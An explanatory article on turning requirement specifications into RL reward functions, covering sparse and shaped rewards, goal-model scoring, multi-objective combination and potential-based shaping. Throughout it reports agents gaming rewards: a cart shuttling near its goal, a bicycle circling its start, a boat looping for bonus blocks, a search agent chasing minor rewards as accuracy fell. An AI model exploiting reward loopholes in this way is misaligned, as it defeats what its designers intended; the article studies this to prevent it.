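# Converting specifications into reward functions for reinforcement learning agents

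## From a list of requirements to a single number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that brings the most reward. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. People who order or build a machine usually describe what they want in a specification rather than in such numbers. A specification is a list of requirements on what the system must do and how. Converting it into a reward function means finding a rule under which an agent that receives a lot of reward also meets the requirements.

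Suppose a driverless warehouse cart is carrying a box that it must deliver to a loading bay. It must take few steps, avoid hitting the shelves, and stand still while an alarm sounds. Delivery is the functional requirement, the cart's purpose. The rest are non-functional requirements, which concern how the cart delivers the box.

Requirements also differ in how strict they are. The designer will not trade a hard requirement for anything else, and here the requirements about the alarm and the shelves are hard. Speed is soft, since a slower trip is acceptable if it is safer. Delivery is the cart's whole purpose, but it must also give way to the hard requirements. If the alarm never stops, the cart should stand still with its box.

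*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar robot to show how much a designer has to decide before training can start. The designer must choose when during the trip to give rewards, how large the penalty for a collision should be compared with the reward for a successful move, and how fine-grained the feedback should be. The specification doesn't determine any of these choices, and each one affects what the robot learns.

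### States, policies and returns

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. The cart's state consists of the square it occupies on the warehouse floor, whether the alarm is sounding, how many steps have passed, and whether the cart has broken a rule so far. An action is one of the choices open to the agent. The cart can move one square in any of four directions, or wait. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, and training is a search for a good policy.

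The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the starting state (or a distribution over starting states), and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. Many definitions also include the reward function and the discount factor, explained below. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Ordinary reward functions also ignore earlier events, so the cart's state has to include a record of past offences. Without it, no reward at the end of the trip could depend on a collision near the start. Jothimurugan and colleagues make the usual assumption that the agent knows the states and actions but not the probabilities. It has to discover those by acting, often in a simulator that can return the cart to the start as many times as necessary.

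One run from start to finish is an episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and there may be several. Suppose the cart's reward is 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.95. Delivery on the tenth step gives a return of 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, while delivery on the twentieth gives 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. So discounting already favours short trips, even if the designer didn't intend it.

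*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives a textbook-style reward function for moving around a grid, with +10 for a step that reaches the goal and −1 for any other step. Without discounting, if the loading bay is ten squares away, the direct trip earns nine times −1 plus 10, a total of 1. A twelve-step trip earns −1. This reward covers the delivery and speed requirements, and it is sensible for a grid with nothing else in it.

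In the warehouse, rewarding speed while leaving out other requirements is dangerous. Suppose that the alarm sounds for six steps. A cart that waits loses 6 points of reward, so the optimal policy keeps driving. If clipping the corner of a shelf saves two steps, the optimal policy clips the shelf. When breaking an omitted requirement saves time, the reward for speed gives the agent an incentive to break it, rather than leaving the agent indifferent.

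### One reward for the whole specification

The obvious fix is to check the entire specification at the end of the cart's run and give a reward of 1 if the cart met every requirement and 0 if it did not.

This reward describes the task well. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that, when a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies the specification, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. This is because the reward is 1 exactly when the run succeeds and always arrives at the same step, so the expected return is the probability of success times a constant.

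But the agent almost never receives this reward. An all-or-nothing check needs a cut-off for "few steps". Suppose it is ten, and only one ten-step route leads to the bay. An untrained cart picks among its five actions at random, so its chance of picking the right one ten times in a row is 1 in 5¹⁰, or 1 in 9,765,625. On average, it will need nearly ten million episodes to earn its first reward, even if no alarm ever goes off. There are better ways to explore than picking at random, but until the first success the rewards give no information about where to look, because a run that delivers the box in eleven steps earns 0, the same as a run that drives straight into a shelf.

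The check has also changed the specification by turning speed from a soft requirement into a hard one. Because of the cut-off, an eleven-step delivery is now worth no more than no delivery.

Rewards that are zero nearly everywhere are called sparse. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward function that exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse and hard to learn from, and that designers often replace it with a dense one, which gives feedback much more frequently. Designers then have to decide what the extra feedback should reward.

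### A bonus for getting closer

For a delivery cart, the natural choice is to reward progress. The cart still receives 10 for delivery, but it also receives 1 for every step that brings it closer to the bay. A step away gives a reward of 0. Now even an untrained cart gets useful feedback within its first few moves.

It also lets the cart earn reward without delivering anything. A cart that keeps stepping forward and back collects a bonus on every second step. If an episode ends only on delivery and the bay is ten squares away, three policies have the following returns.

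| What the cart does | Return at γ = 0.95 | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight to the bay | 14.3 | 18.7 |
| Steps forward and back at the start, for ever | 10.3 | 50.3 |
| Drives to the square beside the bay, then steps back and forth for ever | 13.5 | 54.1 |

The warehouse and the specification are the same in both columns, but the optimal policy changes with γ. At γ = 0.95, the optimal policy is to drive straight to the bay, as intended. At γ = 0.99, it is the one in the last row, where the agent takes the box to within one square of its destination and keeps it there.

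A larger reward for delivery would help, but how large it must be depends on the discount factor γ. On the square beside the bay, delivering is worth the delivery reward plus one last bonus, while shuttling for ever is worth γ/(1 − γ²). The delivery reward therefore has to exceed roughly 49 at γ = 0.99 and roughly 499 at γ = 0.999. Changing γ after tuning the rewards may break a reward function that used to work.

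In the best-known historical case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way. The agent rode "in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point".

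It makes more sense for the bicycle to circle its starting point than to circle the goal, as it does in some later retellings. On a circle around the starting point, the rider spends half of each lap heading towards the goal and earning reward, and the other half heading away without penalty. If the reward were proportional to the distance gained on a faraway goal, each lap with a radius of 20 metres would earn reward for about 40 metres of progress. A bicycle on a perfect circle around the goal would never get any closer to it, so it would never earn the reward for approaching.

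The physics of the bicycle also contributed to the circling. Randløv and Alstrøm pointed out that circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle. Their agent was still learning to balance, so circling was easy as well as rewarded. The case is good evidence that a bonus for approaching the goal can reward an agent for making no net progress, but it is weaker evidence about how readily agents find such loopholes when the physics doesn't make them easy to exploit.

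In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, and they gave the agent an additional reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. DeepMind (2020) points out that the additional reward had changed the optimal policy. Longer training or a better learning algorithm would not have sent the boat to the finish line, because circling earned more reward than finishing the race.

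One fix is to penalize the agent for retreating as much as it is rewarded for approaching. With a penalty of 1 for each step away, a step forward and a step back at γ = 0.99 together yield 0.01 instead of 1. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that are not potential-based. Potential-based shaping accounts for such gains and losses exactly and leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

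### Two jobs for one number

The all-or-nothing reward describes the task correctly but gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. The approach bonus gives it plenty, but at the wrong discount factor it describes a different task. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute these failures to reward design that conflates task specification (what the agent should accomplish) with reward shaping (which rewards will help it learn to do so).

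The primary reward defines the task, and a separate shaping reward is added to it as guidance. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes the same distinction and mostly discusses the "environmental reward", its term for the reward before anyone adds shaping. The term "reward shaping" is not used consistently. Ibrahim and colleagues at one point reserve it for changes that speed up learning without altering the optimal policy, and at another describe it as the most common name for reward design methods in general. The approach bonus counts as shaping only in the broad sense.

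We can tell whether a reward defines the goal or only guides the agent toward it by asking whether anyone would care if the rewarded event didn't happen. Warehouse staff would complain if the box never arrived, but they don't care whether the cart was closer to the bay after its fourth step than after its third. Being closer is useful only because it leads to delivery.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example in which rewarding such a means as though it were an end causes serious harm. The agent does not simply do the task through the same intermediate steps as a person would.

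The example has three states. In the common state the agent earns 0, and at each step it has only a small probability ε of leaving for the instrumental state. There it earns −1 per step and may stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. Success is measured by the average reward per step over an endless run. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, one full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer instead sets the reward for the instrumental state to 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Going round now appears to earn about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state appears to earn 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get in this environment.

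Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make the example so sensitive. The agent cannot visit the rewarding state often, and it can linger in a state that is valuable only because it leads there. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general result to future work. Still, the cart has much the same features, since it can deliver its box only once per episode but can visit the square beside the bay any number of times.

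Whether a reward term belongs to the primary reward or serves as guidance depends on the specification, not on its formula. In the grid example, the cart's specification includes speed, so the penalty of 1 per step belongs to the primary reward. In another warehouse, where delivery time does not matter, a designer might add the same penalty to stop the agent from wandering during training, and there it would be guidance. A designer who has not yet decided which requirements belong to the task cannot work this out later from the reward function.

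## Scoring each requirement and combining the scores

After deciding which requirements belong to the task, the designer needs to give each one a requirement score, a number that measures how fully the system meets it in a given state. To write the score, the designer makes four choices that a phrase like "take few steps" doesn't specify: what to observe, which function to apply to the observation, how to fit the result into the range from 0 to 1, and whether a high number means good or bad.

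### From a sentence to a number

The step count at delivery is the obvious measure of the warehouse cart's speed. If the designer considers ten steps ideal and thirty worthless, the score can be (30 − steps)/20, cut off at 0 and 1. A twelve-step trip then scores 0.9 and a twenty-step trip 0.5, so speed stays a soft requirement. Most non-functional requirements need a graded score like this. Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, point out that systems generally meet goals about safety, performance or usability to some degree rather than absolutely. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026) pairs each non-functional goal with a "quality function", which turns performance indicators into a level of satisfaction.

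A graded score can rank outcomes wrongly even when it looks reasonable. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* discusses measuring a self-driving car's progress by the share of the route it completes. Under this measure, a car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most commuters would prefer the second car because most of a trip's value comes from arriving, but the score counts every kilometre equally.

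To normalise a measurement, the designer picks the values that count as 0 and as 1. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that transcribes document pages into text. The reward used to train it has thirty-four terms, one of which penalises excess length. If the correct transcription has 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), the penalty is 0 for outputs of up to 1,300 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at 2,300 tokens and stays at 1 for anything longer.

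Before training, Rangapur and colleagues tested every term on constructed answers and found faults that are easy to miss in a formula. When a term returned a middling score because it had nothing to compare, an empty answer received a quarter of the total. A check on reading order would have given credit to an empty page, since an empty sequence is always in order. Similarly, a cart that never moves perfectly satisfies the rule against hitting shelves.

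A score can measure satisfaction, with 1 as the best value, or cost, with 0 as the best. To turn a cost C into a score to maximise, a designer can use either −C or 1 − C. The two are interchangeable for choosing among finished designs, but not for an agent that collects the reward at every step, because 1 − C adds an extra point for each step the episode lasts. If the cost is 0.3 per step, a cart that takes longer to finish loses 0.3 for each extra step under −C but gains 0.7 under 1 − C.

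### A parking rover, scored from the leaves up

Chan, Zilberman and Cheng (2026), in *GO4RES*, bring these choices together in a goal model, a tree diagram that requirements engineers use to break a broad goal into smaller ones. In their main example, a rover learns to park. The root goal, that the rover parks by itself, has four weighted subgoals: park in an open spot (1), avoid collisions (3), finish as soon as possible (1), and find a spot with enough space for disabled parking (0.5). Chan and colleagues label collision avoidance as functional and speed as non-functional. These labels help people read the tree but don't affect the calculation.

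The splitting continues until a sensor can measure each goal. Parking in the spot divides into alignment with the markings, which a side camera measures as an angle, and being centred, which GPS measures as a distance. Avoiding collisions divides into not touching anything, which a pressure sensor in the bumper measures, and keeping a distance from objects. Keeping a distance has two leaves, one for lidar (a laser range sensor) and one for radar. A clock measures the time taken, and the lidar also counts the vehicles near the target spot. Each leaf has a "utility function", code that reads the sensor and returns a value from 0 to 1.

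GO4RES minimises by default, so these values are costs. When a higher measurement is better, as with distance from obstacles, the cost is 1 minus the measurement.

Each split in the tree is either an AND or an OR. In ordinary goal modelling, an AND means that the parent goal requires all of its subgoals, and an OR means that one subgoal is enough. GO4RES replaces this logic with arithmetic. An AND becomes a weighted average, with each weight divided by the sum of the weights at that split. For an OR, the program multiplies each subgoal's cost by its weight and then takes the minimum or the maximum, whichever the developer has selected. It works upwards from the leaves until a single formula remains at the root:

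cost = (1/5.5) × parking + (3/5.5) × collisions + (1/5.5) × time + (0.5/5.5) × space

The 5.5 is the sum of the four top weights. Parking and collisions are each the average of two equally weighted subgoals, so the shares of the total are in elevenths. The last column lists example costs for a rover that is partway into a spot with an object nearby.

| Requirement | Sensor | Share of total | Cost in this state |
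|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the markings | Side camera | 1/11 | 0.2 |
| Centred in the spot | GPS | 1/11 | 0.4 |
| Far from objects | Lidar (0.9) or radar (0.5) | 3/11 | min(0.3 × 0.9, 1 × 0.5) = 0.27 |
| No contact | Bumper | 3/11 | 0 |
| Finished soon | Clock | 2/11 | 0.3 |
| Space around the spot | Lidar | 1/11 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each cost by its share and adding the results gives 2.51/11, or about 0.23. With the sign reversed, the agent's reward for this state is −0.23.

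### Two sensors and a minimum

The goal of keeping a distance from objects is the tree's only OR node. Chan and colleagues give the lidar a weight of 0.3, which could reflect training in fog, and the radar a weight of 1. In the example, the lidar detects an object at a tenth of its range, a cost of 0.9, and the radar detects one at half its range, a cost of 0.5. Multiplying each cost by its weight gives 0.27 for the lidar and 0.5 for the radar. The formula takes the smaller value, so the sensor the designer trusts less determines the result.

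This will happen often because the weighted lidar cost can never exceed 0.3, so the lidar determines the result whenever the radar cost is above 0.3. If fog makes the lidar miss an object, its cost is 0, and so is the cost of the whole goal, even if the radar detects something right in front of the rover. Lowering the lidar's weight to 0 would also make the goal's cost 0 whatever the radar detects, whereas in a weighted average it would only remove the lidar from the calculation.

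Chan and colleagues explain that they chose the minimum to promote distance from the nearest object that either sensor detects. The minimum distance does identify the nearest object, but the formula compares costs, which are higher for nearer objects, so their aim requires the maximum. For objects at distances of 0.1 and 0.5, 1 − min(0.1, 0.5) = max(0.9, 0.5). With the weights unchanged, the maximum is 0.5, from the radar, and the total cost rises from 0.23 to 0.29. With full trust in both sensors, the total would be 0.40.

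Taking the minimum cost suits an OR, because the goal needs only one of its subgoals. The rover has enough room only if both sensors find free space, which is an AND. GO4RES would average the two costs under an AND, so a developer who wants the larger cost to count has to label the split OR and select the maximum.

### What goal models have shown in practice

Chan and colleagues offer the rover as a proof of concept and report no results from a trained policy, so there is no evidence on whether the minimum would lead to collisions. For their other example, they took a formula that earlier researchers had used to evolve antennas for a NASA mission and rebuilt it as a goal model. The two examples show that a tree can generate a reward formula whose terms developers can trace back to requirements. It is still unknown whether such formulas train better agents or save developers from mistakes.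 Chan and colleagues leave the formal definition of how scores combine to a later paper, and developers still have to find the weights themselves.

Chan and colleagues call tuning those weights "reward shaping", but they do not claim that it preserves the optimal policies. Unlike potential-based shaping, this tuning changes the task itself, and developers usually do it because they want different behaviour.

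Schwan and Glesner (2025), in *Iterative Environment Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Goal-Oriented Specification*, trained agents from goal trees on four standard control problems. Each leaf in a tree is a region of the state space instead of a graded measurement. For a pendulum, the region is within 15 degrees of upright at low speed. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering a region, −1 for leaving it, and 0 on every other step, so it can't build up reward by going in and out. An AND requires the agent to be in all the regions at once, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "and" than an average is.

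Schwan and Glesner conclude that developers can produce working agents by refining a tree over several rounds of training. But they set the pendulum's target region by looking at where agents ended up when trained on the original reward function, which already worked. That is easier than starting from a specification.

The logic that combines requirements can also be kept separate from the reward calculation. Liaskos, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Driven Design and Generation of Training Simulators for Reinforcement Learning*, model a furniture maker who must choose suppliers and workshops. AND and OR determine only whether an order is complete. The reward is the total of separate quality scores, such as reputation, which gains 1 when materials arrive on time, loses 1 for poor workmanship and loses 5 if the materials never arrive. Completing an order adds nothing to the reward, so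 the designer must ensure that the quality scores reflect the value of completing it.

### The prices inside a weighted sum

A weighted sum sets a fixed trade-off between every pair of requirements. In the rover's formula, full pressure on the bumper adds a penalty of 3/11 and using up the whole time allowance adds 2/11, so a bump at a third of full pressure is penalized as much as using half the time allowance. Half the allowance is 30 seconds if the time penalty, before weighting, reaches 1 after 60 seconds, and 300 seconds if it reaches 1 after 600. The designer can therefore change the trade-off tenfold by changing the time allowance, without changing any weights.

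Editing the tree can also change the trade-offs between requirements. If a developer adds a third, equally weighted subgoal under collision avoidance, the bumper's share falls from 3/11 to 2/11, and the number of seconds equivalent to one collision falls by a third. The other branches keep their shares. Rangapur and colleagues found that in a flat list whose weights must sum to 1, splitting one target into two terms lowers the weight of all the others. Giving mathematical formulas a separate term cut that term's effective weight by a factor of four.

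In reinforcement learning, the agent also adds up its rewards over the episode, which changes the trade-offs between requirements again. Suppose each step lasts one second, the time penalty reaches 1 after 60 seconds, and there is no discounting. The time term then subtracts a total of 0.64 if the rover parks in 20 seconds and 1.41 if it takes 30. A full-force collision that lasts one step subtracts 0.27. The rover therefore scores higher if it hits two objects to finish ten seconds sooner, even though collision avoidance has three times the weight of speed. Penalties don't accumulate this way in the antenna search, which evaluates each design once, so the same formula can suit one kind of search and fail in another.

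Published reward functions contain trade-offs that hardly anyone would accept. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 20 for a collision, driving with one collision every 20 kilometres scores the same as staying parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* does this kind of calculation for nine reward functions from research on self-driving cars. Under seven of them, a car that crashes halfway through a trip scores higher than one that stays parked. Even under the strictest, driving would score higher than staying parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 are estimated to. Real-world safety standards apply to all but one of the nine, which was for a racing game.

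The same work suggests expressing every requirement in money, so that the terms need no weights. Official figures exist for some outcomes. The US Department of Transportation's "value of statistical life", which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death, was $11.6 million in 2020. Using money makes the prices visible and open to debate, but they are still fixed.

A fixed weight doesn't depend on how well the system already meets a requirement. The rover loses the same amount of reward for giving up ten centimetres of clearance whether the nearest wall is five metres away or ten centimetres away. A curved scoring function can correct this within one requirement, but it can't make the value of one requirement depend on another. For example, it can't make a fast trip worth nothing unless the box arrives.

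### When several requirements must hold together

El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, replace the weighted sum with a power mean. For n scores between 0 and 1, with 1 as the best, it is

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the worst scores more weight. The limit at p = 0 is the geometric mean, and the result approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. El Mabsout and colleagues use p ≤ 0 for AND, so a single score of 0 makes the whole result 0. For OR, they subtract each score from 1, apply AND, and subtract the result from 1. This conversion, which the rover's formula lacks, turns a minimum into a maximum.

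The choice of how to combine scores matters most when requirements compete. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, an agent puts effort a into one requirement and b into another, each between 0 and 1, and the scores are a(1 − b) and b(1 − a). The highest possible sum is 1, which the agent gets by meeting one requirement fully and ignoring the other. The highest possible minimum is 0.25, which the agent gets by setting both efforts to one half. The sum is then 0.5, so a designer who needs both requirements has to accept a lower total.

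A power mean also limits how badly any one requirement can fail. With two requirements and p = −2, a combined score of 0.5 guarantees that each is at least 0.38, whereas an ordinary average of 0.5 could come from a 1 and a 0. (El Mabsout and colleagues give the figure of 0.38 for a combined score of 0.9, but their formula yields 0.83 there.)

One test of the idea used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose standard reward adds a constant for each step to forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort. With that reward, agents often collected about 1,000 points by standing still. The new formula gives standing still a score of 0.000038. After 48,000 training steps, agents trained with the formula averaged 2,289 on the standard reward, compared with 750 for agents trained without it.

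The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the power mean, because the new formula also drops the constant and adds a requirement that every limb move forward. The method also needs a modified learning algorithm, which combines predictions of each requirement's long-run score rather than the rewards at each step, so the agent can briefly do worse on one requirement to do better overall. El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm learns quickly but reaches a lower final performance.

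### Why a large weight may have little influence

A requirement's weight sets how much each point of its score adds to the total reward, but its influence on training also depends on how much the score varies. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's total reward with the group's average. If all the answers get the same score on one requirement, that score cancels out, however large its weight.

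In one run, when Rangapur and colleagues were training their transcription model, the term for text formatting became the largest influence on the ranking of answers within ten steps. The influence of the term for tables fell by half, and the model got worse at tables.

One remedy is to rescale each reward by its own variation within the group before adding the rewards together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *GDPO* because GRPO loses information by rescaling only the total. For two answers scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO produces the same training signal whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Rescaling each reward separately makes the signal twice as strong in the second case. Their method did better than GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and coding, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition.

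But separate rescaling also discards the relative sizes that the designer chose. Rangapur and colleagues tried it and found that penalties that are nearly always 0 gained as much influence as the terms they were meant to protect. Their model stopped using formatting to avoid the formatting penalty. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which getting the answer right counted for no more than avoiding redundancy. Liu and colleagues apply weights after rescaling, which can restore some priorities, but the variation they divide by changes as the model learns, so the trade-off between requirements keeps changing too.

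Rewards can be rescaled without shifting the trade-offs between requirements during training. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) divides all the terms by one common factor, which preserves their ratios. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) rescales each reward separately, but it measures the reward's mean and spread only once, on a large sample of the model's answers before reinforcement learning starts, and then keeps those values fixed.

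Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. Their solution is to give the easier reward only if the harder one has reached a threshold. *What Broke & Why* reports that a plain sum of rewards led a search agent to collect the minor rewards while its accuracy fell, and that giving them only for correct answers fixed the problem. Under such a rule, minor rewards cannot make up for a wrong answer, so the designer has begun to rank the requirements instead of weighting them.

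## The standard guarantee for potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping adds guidance to a sparse primary reward without changing which policies are optimal. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. On every step from a state s to the next state s′, the agent receives its primary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the warehouse cart, Φ could be minus the number of squares left to the loading bay, which makes it −10 at the start and 0 at the bay. At γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for the first step towards the bay is 0.99 × (−9) + 10, or 1.09. For stepping back, it is 0.99 × (−10) + 9, or −0.90.

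### What the theorem covers

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is, even if Φ rises as the cart moves away from the bay.

The proof uses Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and an optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q-value. Shaping changes each Q-value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same amount for every action in a state, so the order of the actions doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also showed that the same subtraction applies to the values of any policy, optimal or not. This is useful because training rarely ends at an exact optimum. A policy within 0.1 of the best return on the shaped task is also within 0.1 of the best return on the original task.

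They also proved that this form is necessary if the designer knows nothing more about the environment. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any other change to the reward may then make a bad policy optimal. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) explains why. The total effect of shaping is the sum of F over all transitions, each weighted by the expected number of times the agent makes it, with later ones discounted. Arrivals at a state have to balance departures from it, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. With any other formula, the cancellation depends on the particular transition probabilities, so the designer has to know something about them to prove that the bonus is harmless. Even Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ, fails in a discounted task.

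### Adding up an episode

The guarantee can also be checked by adding up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps, from s₀ to s_N:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
+ γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
+ γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)
+ …
+ γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1})

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This is a telescoping sum, and after the cancellation

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

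The agent is in s₀ before it acts, so the term Φ(s₀) shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows.

The cart with the approach bonus got its highest return at γ = 0.99 by shuttling beside the bay forever. With the potential above and the same 10 points for delivery, the cart gets a return of 10 if it stands still or shuttles forever, no matter where it shuttles. Driving straight to the bay returns 19.1, and the difference of 9.1 equals the discounted delivery reward.

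### The potential of the last state

When an episode ends at step N, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the sum. This term depends on the agent's actions, which determine where and when the episode stops.

Grześ gives an example in which an agent can move from a state with a potential of 0 to either of two end states. The right one has a primary reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the wrong one has a primary reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for entering the right end state and 1,000γ for entering the wrong one, so the wrong one gives more reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the rewards are 109.9 and 990.

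Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step. That only moves the problem one state back, since the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state. Setting the terminal potential to zero solves the problem. The last step then has a shaping reward of −Φ(s_{N−1}), which cancels any potential the agent has built up along the way.

The terminal potential also explains why −C and 1 − C can train different behaviour, although they differ only by a constant. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to every reward amounts to shaping with a constant potential. For 1 extra point per step at γ = 0.99, that potential is −100. This changes nothing in a task that never ends, but in an episode, a terminal potential of zero would require an extra 100 points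 on the last step. Switching from −C to 1 − C doesn't add those points, so the cart gains by taking longer.

Grześ's rule also applies to episodes that a time limit cuts off, since the state where a run stops is terminal for that run. Suppose the cart gets a reward of 1 for delivery, its potential is 10 minus the distance to the bay, and each episode stops after 30 steps. The designer sets the potential to zero at the bay but not when the time limit ends an episode. At γ = 0.99, a cart that drives to the square beside the bay and waits there gets a shaped return of 0.99³⁰ × 9, or 6.7, while a cart that delivers the box in ten steps gets 0.91.

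*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) keeps the ordinary potential at the time limit and calculates the possible error. With a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 30 steps, the bound would be 74%. Keeping the ordinary potential can even be the right choice if the time limit is only a convenience for training. The learner must then treat the cut-off as an interruption and add its own estimate of the return that would have followed.

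### Conditions to check

Before relying on the guarantee, a designer should check that:

- a primary reward exists, since without one there are no original optimal policies to preserve;
- the shaping formula and the learning algorithm use the same γ;
- the terminal potential is zero at every kind of ending, including time limits that belong to the task.

In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses the need for a primary reward. Many current methods replace the task's reward with a learned or generated one. Policy invariance is undefined for these methods unless a further argument connects the replacement to the original.

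The potential should also depend only on the state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 to potentials Φ(s, a) that depend on both the state and the action. Shaping with such a potential subtracts Φ(s, a) from the Q-values, which can change the ranking of the actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses.

### Changing potentials, several agents and several rewards

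A designer may want to improve Φ during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where the subscript is the time at which the agent arrives in the state. The agent then loses the same amount on leaving a state that it received on arriving, even if the designer has revised Φ in between, so the sum still telescopes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to refine its potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma warns that these values are harder to track when an algorithm stores old steps and learns from them again later, because Φ may have changed since.

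With several agents, the counterpart of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko, and independently Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria. In the version by Lu and colleagues, each agent can have its own potential.

Here too, Grześ found that a nonzero terminal potential can be harmful. In a two-step game for two agents, the first agent's opening move leads either to a safe branch with a reward of 9 or to a risky one, where both agents get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. No equilibrium ends at −10, because the first agent could switch to the safe branch. A large enough potential on the −10 ending creates such an equilibrium. With a potential of 30 and γ = 0.9, reaching that ending earns −10 + 27 = 17, more than any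 other ending.

A designer can also keep the requirement scores as a vector instead of adding them up. This usually gives a Pareto front rather than a single best policy. The front consists of the policies that no other policy can beat on one score without doing worse on another. Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues (2017) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping leaves the Pareto front unchanged, with one agent or several. The designer still has to choose a policy from the front.

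### Making other bonuses safe

A bonus, such as "reward the cart for moving right or down," is often easier to write down than a potential. Several research groups have looked for a way to convert any such bonus into a form that does not change the optimal policy.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learns a potential during training from the bonus the designer wrote. The potential depends on both state and action, and once it converges, the shaping reward approximates that bonus. They claimed that the method preserves the optimal policies if the potential starts at zero.

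Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, refuted this claim in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. Shaping lowers each Q-value by the current potential, but the original proof used the initial potential, so starting the potential at zero helps only on the first step. When they tested the method on a four-square grid with a bonus for moving away from the goal, the agent did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back before each choice fixed this, but the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no bonus, even when the bonus rewarded the right moves.

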